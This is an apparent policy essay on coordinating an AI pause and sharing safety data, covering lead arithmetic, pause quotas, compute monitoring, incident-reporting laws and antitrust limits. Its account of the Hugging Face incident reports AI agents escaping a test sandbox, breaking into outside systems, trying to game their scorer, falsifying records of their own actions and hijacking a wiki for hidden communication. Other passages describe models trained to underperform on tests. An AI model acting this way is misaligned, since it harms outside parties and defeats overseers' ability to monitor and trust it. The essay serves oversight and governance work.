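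Amodei has not ruled out a real stop. In the November essay, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A week later, he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a freeze is very unlikely. His condition is close to the one Anthropic had set in June.

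### The arithmetic of the lead

Amodei's second step leaves China out. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks that without China, democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A lead here means the months of progress that separate the firms under an obligation from the best firm outside it.

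Let *L* be the lead in months and *s* the speed of the participating firms as a share of their normal speed. If the outsiders continue at full speed, they gain 1 − *s* months of progress every month, so the lead lasts for

$$T = \frac{L}{1 - s}$$

The table uses a lead of six months. The last column assumes that the outsiders slow down half as much as the participants, for reasons explained below.

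| Participants' speed | Months until the lead is gone | Progress they make meanwhile, in months | Delay to their own schedule, in months | Months until the lead is gone if outsiders slow half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 | 18 | 6 | 48 |

If the participants work at three-quarter speed, their lead lasts 24 months, four times as long as if they stop. But they make 18 months of progress in that time, so they reach any given level of capability at most six months later than they would have at full speed. The same six-month limit applies in every row, which is why Amodei's claim holds as long as the outsiders don't slow down.

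The participants can choose when to use the time. A full stop gives researchers six months with today's models. The AI Futures Project would save more of the time for later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with the safety research. But waiting is risky, because a government may change its mind, or people may not agree that the dangerous stage has arrived until it has passed.

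The assumption that outsiders continue at full speed is probably too pessimistic. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use methods that Americans discovered, so they have less to copy when the Americans slow down. Let *d* be the share of the outsiders' progress that depends on the leaders. The lead then lasts for

$$T = \frac{L}{(1 - d)(1 - s)}$$

If half of the outsiders' progress depends on the leaders, all the times in the table double, and the total delay rises from six months to twelve.

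The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer of 2026 that the American lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. In the formula, these figures imply that between a third and two thirds of Chinese progress depends on American work. Nobody has measured this share directly. *America First*, an article on slowing the frontier through American companies alone, suggests measuring it by working out how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. The article calls its own argument speculation.

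Even if the estimate is right, outsiders might advance at nearly full speed for some months before slowing down, because they could keep learning from models that are already available. The United States could also lose its lead suddenly if someone stole the best American model. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state. It argues that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead in the end, because there would be fewer powerful models to steal in the meantime.

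Estimates of the gap depend on what one counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but it compares models, whereas the longer estimate measures what each country could build with its chips. Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" in frontier models, which favours the longer estimate if the advantage lasts. Bauschard objects to any single number because China might be behind in the best model and ahead in robots or factories, and because a gap matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. For planning a pause, though, the relevant gap is in the capability the pause is meant to delay, such as automated AI research.

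The participants' lead also depends on who joins. Suppose the best Chinese developer is six months behind and the next-best outsider is twelve. If the Chinese developer joins, the lead grows from six months to twelve, and a full stop can last twice as long. Chinese developers would probably all join or all stay out, since the decision would depend on their government. There has been some progress between the US and Chinese governments. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

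The main question is how much time safety research needs. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers could just about gain a year by themselves. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

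Nobody knows which estimate of the time needed is right. But a delay of a few months requires the participation of only the American frontier developers, a delay of about a year requires all of them and some luck, and anything much longer requires the Chinese developers too. An American slowdown is also reversible, because, as the AI Futures Project points out, American developers could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. There is therefore little reason to put off the domestic steps until a treaty exists.

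### Whom each assignment favours

Once it is clear which firms have to take part, they still have to agree on what each one does. The main options have very different effects on competition.

| Assignment | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Only the leader stops | The firm in second place |
| Every firm above a threshold stops | The current leader, firms with large sales, and firms just below the threshold |
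| Each firm may use the same percentage of its computing power for development | Firms with the most chips and customers |
| Each firm may use the same amount of computing power for development | Smaller firms, and firms with efficient methods |
| Every firm waits for a fixed time after each new model | Firms that depend least on AI for their own research |

If only the leader stops, the lead in the formula is its lead over the next American firm. If that lead is one month, a full stop achieves one month of delay before a rival is ahead, and perhaps less if the rival is less careful. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one developer would change which firm is ahead without creating any wider way of deciding what to do.

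Stopping every firm above a threshold is the simplest way to gain time quickly. It preserves the ranking of firms, which benefits the leader, and firms with popular products can support themselves for longer than a laboratory with nothing to sell. The threshold also benefits firms below it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Dune, the invented firm whose best model took 4 × 10²⁵, could continue training and more than double the size of its runs. A pause therefore needs a lower threshold than a transparency law does, or it must bar firms below the threshold from surpassing the paused firms' models.

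The AI Futures Project prefers quotas for a longer slowdown. In its example, each company must use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because a regulator could not easily tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the safety share to improve its models, but its competitors would benefit too. The Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, so that little harm would follow if a company used all of it to improve capabilities.

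A percentage preserves existing inequalities between firms. If one firm has 2 million chips and another has 500,000, 5 percent gives them 100,000 and 25,000. Giving each firm 25,000 would make them equal, but the larger firm would object that it had paid for chips it couldn't use. A quota per firm also gives a company a reason to split in two, so it would need a rule on affiliates like California's. The requirement to serve customers is hardest on a laboratory with few customers, which might have to rent out its chips or leave them idle.

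Waiting periods let companies train as much as they like and mainly burden those that use AI most in their research. According to the AI Futures Project, they allow faster progress than quotas do while models are weak, and slow it more once models become powerful. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have little reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect it to hardly slow anyone down.

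However, the effect of a pause depends on how it is worded. Anthropic's 14-day pledge covers what Anthropic does with a new model. If Anthropic released a model during those 14 days, the pledge would not stop a competitor from using that model in its own research. The Project's nine-month wait avoids this problem because it applies to every new model, whoever made it.

A limit on risk would be more precise than any of these. The AI Futures Project described a system where outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and companies must stay below a ceiling of, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could then advance faster by becoming safer. That ceiling is very high, because if three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The Project proposed such a high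 ceiling only because it estimated the risk of an unrestrained race at 75 percent.

These estimates are also easy to dispute. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm it disliked, which is harder with a quota that applies to everyone. The Project first called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. By December, Lifland was instead recommending limits on computing power for research, arguing that risk assessment isn't ready. That seems right for now, since an auditor can count chips more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

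### What cloud firms and chipmakers could do

Large training runs are hard to hide from the company that supplies the chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would take almost 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. To finish in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 such chips. A cloud firm that rents out the chips knows who has reserved them, for how long, and how much electricity they use, even if it can't read the customer's data.

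Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data with one another, while chips that serve customers usually work in smaller groups and send their answers out of the building. Network taps, which measure or copy this traffic, could also help an inspector tell the two apart. The distinction is becoming less clear because much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and grading the results, and running those attempts looks a lot like serving customers.

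A cloud firm with a legal order or suitable contracts could report reservations above a certain size, refuse to rent chips for a forbidden training run, or disconnect a customer that started one. It would need protection if it cut off a customer by mistake. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a conflict of interest because they rent computing power to other developers and also train their own models. Each could report on its rivals while nobody reported on it, so somebody independent has to inspect the data centres that a developer owns.

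Chipmakers have less control over a pause that starts immediately. They know who bought their chips and can delay new deliveries, but chips already in use will keep running for years. They could do more to prepare for later pauses by building chips that report their location or record how much computation they have done, and by restricting some chips to running existing models. Buyers would have to trust that these features did not also expose their data or let a foreign government switch the chips off.

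Amodei supports three American bills on chips, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. Such export controls could lengthen the American lead, and with it the time available for a slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to join one. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

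The AI Futures Project thinks government-backed auditors inside the companies would be enough for a pause within the United States. An agreement with China would need stronger checks, because a state can tamper with equipment or build an undeclared data centre. The Project calls such hidden capacity "dark compute" and recommends limiting it before any agreement starts. If there were no time to prepare, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, which would be costly but comparatively easy to check.

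### Signs that a firm is evading a pause

Some evasion would show up in the accounts. If a developer reports that its chips are serving customers, the electricity bill, the number of customer requests and the revenue should roughly match. Large payments to a little-known company for data or computing power should also prompt questions. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have an outside firm generate training data with the developer's models and then buy the data back. The whole exchange would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations.

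Companies could also exploit the wording of the rule. A company under a waiting period could release ten small updates, none of which counts as significantly more capable, and use each one immediately. A company under a quota could describe capability research as safety work. A company that has stopped training could stockpile data and improved methods, then advance quickly when the pause ends. A sudden jump in ability soon after work resumes would suggest stockpiling, but the time the pause was meant to gain would already be lost.

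A company can also make test results misleading by training a model to perform badly on tests of its AI research ability. Auditors can check for this by training a copy on research tasks and seeing whether its scores rise suspiciously fast. They can also search the company's records for signs that anyone taught the model to underperform. Employees are likely to know about any large deception, so whistleblower interviews are useful. The AI Futures Project thinks such interviews might be sufficient for some of these rules if the penalties were harsh.

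Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Customer demand can surge, and engineers can find ways to run an existing model more cheaply without breaking any rule. Since each participant stopped only because the others did, a false accusation could be almost as damaging as real cheating, and one misread electricity bill could end the pause. The adjudicator in Anthropic's list of conditions therefore needs the power to inspect within days, and participants should have to wait for the result before they resume.

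## Assigning the duty to share safety data

A duty to share safety data is easier to assign than a duty to pause. A published warning helps everyone who reads it, whether or not other developers publish their own, while a developer that pauses alone may only lose ground to its rivals. Someone still has to decide which information goes to whom, and some firms would rather not learn things they would then have to report.

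### Who holds the data and who needs it

| Kind of safety data | Who has it first | Who needs it | Who should pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, including near misses | Usually the developer, sometimes the victim | Anyone affected, a public authority, and developers running similar tests | The developer, or the victim if it notices first |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Government experts on the danger in question; rivals and the public in summary | The developer |
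| Weaknesses that other firms' models may share | Whoever finds them | Every developer with a similar model, and the makers of any affected software | The finder, privately at first and publicly once a fix exists |
| Signs of misuse | The developer or cloud firm serving the customer | Other services that the same person may try next, and the police in serious cases | The firm that sees the misuse |

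*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides recipients by what they can do with the information. Governments would receive all of it, including details of ongoing training runs. Rival developers and independent experts would learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not how a firm builds its models. Safeguards are sometimes hard to separate from model-building methods, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

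A firm also has a different reason to withhold information from each recipient. A government can act on a report, but it can also leak the report or use it against the firm. Kolt and colleagues would therefore choose agencies that can keep secrets, understand the material, respond with legal authority and stay independent. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reduce firms' fear of legal exposure by clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A victim's lawyers might still find the facts in the report useful.

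Rivals need to know about a weakness in a model but not how the model was trained, and antitrust law limits what competitors may exchange. Sharing signs of misuse also raises a privacy problem. If a company cuts off someone who was using its chatbot to plan an attack, the next company needs to know the pattern of requests and perhaps the account details, but rarely the conversations themselves.

Evaluators need the most detail, because a summary contains only what its writer noticed and chose to include. The public doesn't need instructions for an attack, at least until the affected companies have fixed the flaw, but it should learn that something happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that outsiders did much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face breach, and that employees of OpenAI's competitors were among those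 asking questions.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

OpenAI's agents carried out that breach during a test of their hacking ability. It is the best-documented case of safety data reaching people late. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents remained unaware of the board |
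| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own staff detected and stopped them | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July |
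| 17 July | OpenAI read the announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI was in the best position to warn others earlier. Its records show that in May, agents had already used Hugging Face users' leaked login credentials. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, and the team that saw the early signs may not have known about the credentials. But if someone had searched the records at that point, Hugging Face could have had six weeks' notice that AI agents were using its customers' accounts.

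The clearest missed opportunity came on 5 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had gained administrator-level control of one of its own systems. It reported the software flaw to the right company, but other developers running the same kind of test would also have wanted to know that the agents were trying to get out. The tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July the agents reached the internet again.

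Hugging Face had far less information but told the public about the intrusion within three days of its end. It could not say whose agents had attacked it, so nobody could yet trace the attack to its source. From 6 July, JFrog could warn other users of its software about the flaw, but it could not see what the agents were doing.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also estimates that monitoring it was already using elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The duty to share information starts inside the company, because a developer can't warn anyone else while the people who know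 about a danger and the people who can act on it are in different teams.

### What METR's investigation added

In late July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the visit was planned for two days. OpenAI asked them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent a total of six days there. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and used AI for much of the reading.

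Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. This corrected OpenAI's July account, which said the agents were after the answers to the test. The difference matters to other developers because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

They also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false output, although all of it came from small trials that were easy to spot. A developer that shares records of an incident can't assume they are accurate, and should keep a copy where its agents can't alter it.

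OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own inquiry among the excluded questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of its models' reasoning. The investigators wrote that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

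METR's investigators said that while drafting, they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a problem every invited investigator has. They said this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by the findings. METR could establish what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI knew what in May and June. California's attorney general doesn't need an invitation to investigate and, according to Mission Local, has since announced an investigation.

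METR now proposes that companies log all incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The same facts under each reporting law

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from the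 state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 7 July 2026. It also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and it requires reports to both a state agency and the attorney general, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Both states require reports within 24 hours in emergencies.

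The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how many days companies have to report a serious incident. The deadlines are in a code of practice that companies may sign as one way of showing that they comply with the Act. The code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

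The table shows when these deadlines would fall in the Hugging Face case if counted from 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover of its own system, or from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 5 July | Report due if it started on 20 July | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August | In force, but state officials said no |
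| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July | Not in force until January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July | Doubtful, because OpenAI never released the main model |

Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Counting from the earlier starting date, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in, and the EU code would have required one a day before it. California's deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended. Even a prompt report might have changed little, since no official could have guessed on 8 July that Hugging Face was the target. A short deadline makes most sense for warning those who may be in danger, while a full report to an authority can wait until the developer understands what happened.

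The definition of an incident was a bigger obstacle than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack arguably meets the first two conditions, but that the third is hard to satisfy. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

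New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would not have started either. Arnold and Llerena think the definition is basically mistaken, because a firm often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has risen, until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in an area such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. That test would have covered the events of 5 July and probably those of late May.

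OpenAI has asked California for a narrower change. It wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation when their conduct could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not another incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to communicate with one another.

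OpenAI filed a report on the wiki case under the EU rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The takeover began in the spring, and OpenAI did not confirm it publicly until 5 September. Because there was no theft or measurable damage, it isn't clear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any. The EU's duties also apply only once a model is on the market. That may exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, and the rules could cover the case if that model was on sale in Europe at the time.

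The United States has no federal deadline to add to the table. In September 2026, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner will keep trying. Talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A national board with the power to demand records could ask the questions METR agreed to leave out.

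State agencies are poor substitutes for a national recipient. They have little expertise in national security, and Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials can share about a company's internal use of its models. California lets its officials send incident reports to the federal government, and they should do so routinely whenever a report concerns hacking or weapons.

### Warnings between rivals and between governments

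Some developers already have a private channel for sharing safety data. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement left out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

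The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or whether it has prevented anything. The agreement seems to cover what OpenAI found on 5 July. Yet in its first public statement on the attack and the updates that followed, OpenAI (2026) mentions contact with the software's maker, Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services and outside reviewers, but doesn't mention notifying other developers. It may have notified them privately, but if it didn't, the agreement failed in the kind of case it was written for.

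Other members could have used the warning, and they had warnings of their own to share. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. In one of Anthropic's four cases, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. They also cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents were probing public data providers for vulnerabilities after ordinary attempts to get data failed. Each company may have seen its own case as a curiosity. If they had shared their cases in the spring, they might have recognised a pattern before anyone was attacked.

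The Forum is also the natural place to share signs of misuse, because a person banned by one company can open an account with another in minutes. When a developer finds a dangerous capability, other members mainly need to know what it is and how the developer tested for it, so they can check their own models.

No such forum connects American and Chinese developers. The incident hotline that the White House took steps to set up with China in September 2026 could help prevent a mistaken accusation. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody publicly identified the attacker. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that people would call the same intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. If the victim had been a Chinese bank,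 the Chinese government might have suspected the American government, and a call over the hotline could have explained that the attack was an accident in a company's test.

But a government can only pass on information it has. OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED, though no federal law required it to report the incident as an AI safety failure. Without reporting duties on both sides, a hotline would depend on companies volunteering the information. A hotline also suits brief warnings better than test results, which might show the other side how to build something dangerous.

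### Why one firm can act alone, and why it may not want to

Suppose six firms each find one weakness. A firm that reports its weakness loses 2 units through staff time, bad publicity and legal risk, and each of the other five firms gains 1 unit. If only one firm reports, it loses 2 units and the others gain 5 between them. If all six report, each is 3 units better off. In general, with *n* firms, a loss of *c* to the reporting firm and a gain of *b* to each of the others, a report benefits the group overall whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*.

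A single report is valuable even if no other developer reports, which may not be true of a pause. This makes it much harder for a developer to justify staying silent because its competitors do. Reporting is still a burden, however, and a firm that stayed silent while the other five reported would gain 5 units, compared with 3 if it joined them.

Kolt and colleagues propose to deal with this through reciprocity, so that only developers that contribute information receive it. In the example, a silent firm would then get nothing, so it would do better to join. Reciprocity works well for routine test results but would be a mistake for urgent warnings, because an excluded firm's customers would be in danger too, and Hugging Face would probably not have qualified for a group limited to developers. Anyone directly threatened by a known danger should get the warning, whether or not they have contributed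 information.

Reciprocity also does nothing about firms that avoid learning what risks their models pose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A firm that makes no serious assessment has little to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law with no minimum standard for assessments gives firms an incentive not to look for risks. New York's "reasonable belief" rule helps when a firm has the facts but refuses to draw the conclusion, but not when it never collected them.

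Penalties may not outweigh the incentive to keep quiet. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business and lawsuits. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, so keeping quiet is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out, leaving aside the damage to the company's reputation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million, so reporting is cheaper on average once the chance of discovery and a full fine exceeds about 2 percent. But a fine for failing to report an incident does not deter a company that never noticed the incident.

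The German wiki shows this gap, since outside researchers found the takeover and none of the official monitoring detected it. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, keep the records, and let an outsider search a sample of them. A company that failed to monitor its agents would then break the law, regardless of what monitoring would have found. Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find. California's portal accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

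Firms that disclose incidents also need some protection, because they face questions that their silent rivals avoid. OpenAI faced such questions from Congress and California's attorney general. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems early. That suits near misses and common weaknesses, but not an attack on another company, because the victim has to know whom to ask for help.

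For small firms, the burden depends on whether the duty is to notify or to investigate. A notice with California's four items would take a few hours to write. An investigation like the one at Hugging Face is beyond most start-ups. METR's team estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and METR's at 91. A fair rule would require every developer to send a short notice within days, and a full report only after a serious incident, with outside help for firms that can't produce one.

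Different forms and deadlines also create extra work. A developer active in California, New York, Illinois and the EU could soon have to report the same incident to five public bodies on at least three timetables. That is a nuisance for OpenAI, but a serious distraction for a twenty-person firm handling an emergency. California and New York can both accept compliance with a suitable federal rule instead, but Congress or a federal agency would have to write one first. Until then, the states could at least agree on a common form.

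## Keeping agreements between rivals within antitrust law

A developer can report an incident on its own, but joining a coordinated pause or a shared testing body requires dealing with its competitors. Antitrust law, known in Europe as competition law, restricts what competitors may agree on. Rivals who agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and customers can't switch to another supplier because every supplier has cut back. An agreement to train fewer or weaker models is also an agreement to produce less, even if everyone who signs it is trying to prevent a catastrophe.

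### Two American standards

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and agreed limits on output, are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff has proved that such an agreement exists, the court doesn't consider any justification for it.

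Felstead argues that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically because they are so likely to harm competition. The quotation is accurate, but the Court made an exception in that case, which concerned a college sports association's limit on how many football games its members could televise. Because competing teams must agree on some rules to play at all, the Court weighed the limit's effects before striking it down. AI developers can't easily use that reasoning, since each can build a model without the others' consent. They would have to argue that courts know too little about safety pauses to condemn them automatically, and no court has ruled on this.

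Even if a court did weigh the effects, a safety argument might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), Felstead's other main case, an association had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The judgment is even less helpful to AI companies than Felstead's summary suggests, because the Court also mentioned cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and wrote that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

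Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything. The scale is certainly different, but unsafe bridges also endanger people who never hired an engineer. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself is too dangerous, so a safety argument has a better chance if it is also an argument about competition. For instance, hospitals may buy more AI products if they can trust a common test, so the test could enlarge the market.

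Losing such a case can be very expensive. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their loss, so a pause that cost customers $300 million could lead to $900 million in damages. They could collect all of it from one participant, which would have no right to make the others contribute. State attorneys general can sue even when the federal agencies decide not to, and the Justice Department can prosecute automatic violations as crimes. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court deters companies even from collaborations that would probably survive a legal challenge.

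### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on "production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that fits a cap on training well. When an agreement restricts competition "by object", the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had harmful effects. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut surplus capacity restricted competition by object, even though the industry was struggling.

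In principle, though, European law lets firms justify any restriction. They must prove that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission accepted such a justification from Europe's washing-machine makers, who had agreed to stop making their least efficient machines. Buyers saved electricity, the environment benefited, and the companies still competed on price and quality.

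The Commission took a different view of an agreement between Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or $3 billion for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion.

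An agreement to stop releasing one kind of model shown to be unsafe would resemble the washing-machine case. A general cap on progress would be harder to defend because it would also delay harmless improvements. The companies would have to prove that no milder measure would work.

### Three agreements compared

| Agreement | What each firm gives up | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
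| Exchanging results of safety tests | Some secrecy | Courts would probably weigh the effects; low risk if the firms leave out commercial plans | Usually lawful on the same condition |
| Adopting a common safety standard | If the standard is binding, the freedom to sell models that fail it | Courts would probably weigh the effects; moderate risk | Usually lawful if open and voluntary |
| Capping the pace of training | The freedom to improve its models as fast as it can | Possibly illegal automatically; high risk | Probably a restriction by object; high risk |

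Exchanging test results is the safest of the three because each firm still decides alone what to train and when to release it. If a developer tells its rivals that a new model escaped its test environment in 3 of 50 runs and explains how to repeat the test, they can better check their own models. But if it adds that it will therefore hold the model back until March, they learn that they can relax their own schedules. Release dates, prices and plans for buying computing power should stay out of the exchange. An independent body can collect the results and remove such details before sharing the results with other firms. The agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in 2025 suggests their lawyers found a limited exchange acceptable.

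A common safety standard can do more good, but it also lets established firms exclude competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring filled a meeting of an American fire safety association with recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. A maker of plastic pipe sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Large AI developers could similarly write a standard that only a company with hosted models and a huge safety department can meet. The risk is lower if outsiders can take part, the criteria rest on published evidence, and the standard is voluntary. But a voluntary standard may not protect anyone from the least careful developer.

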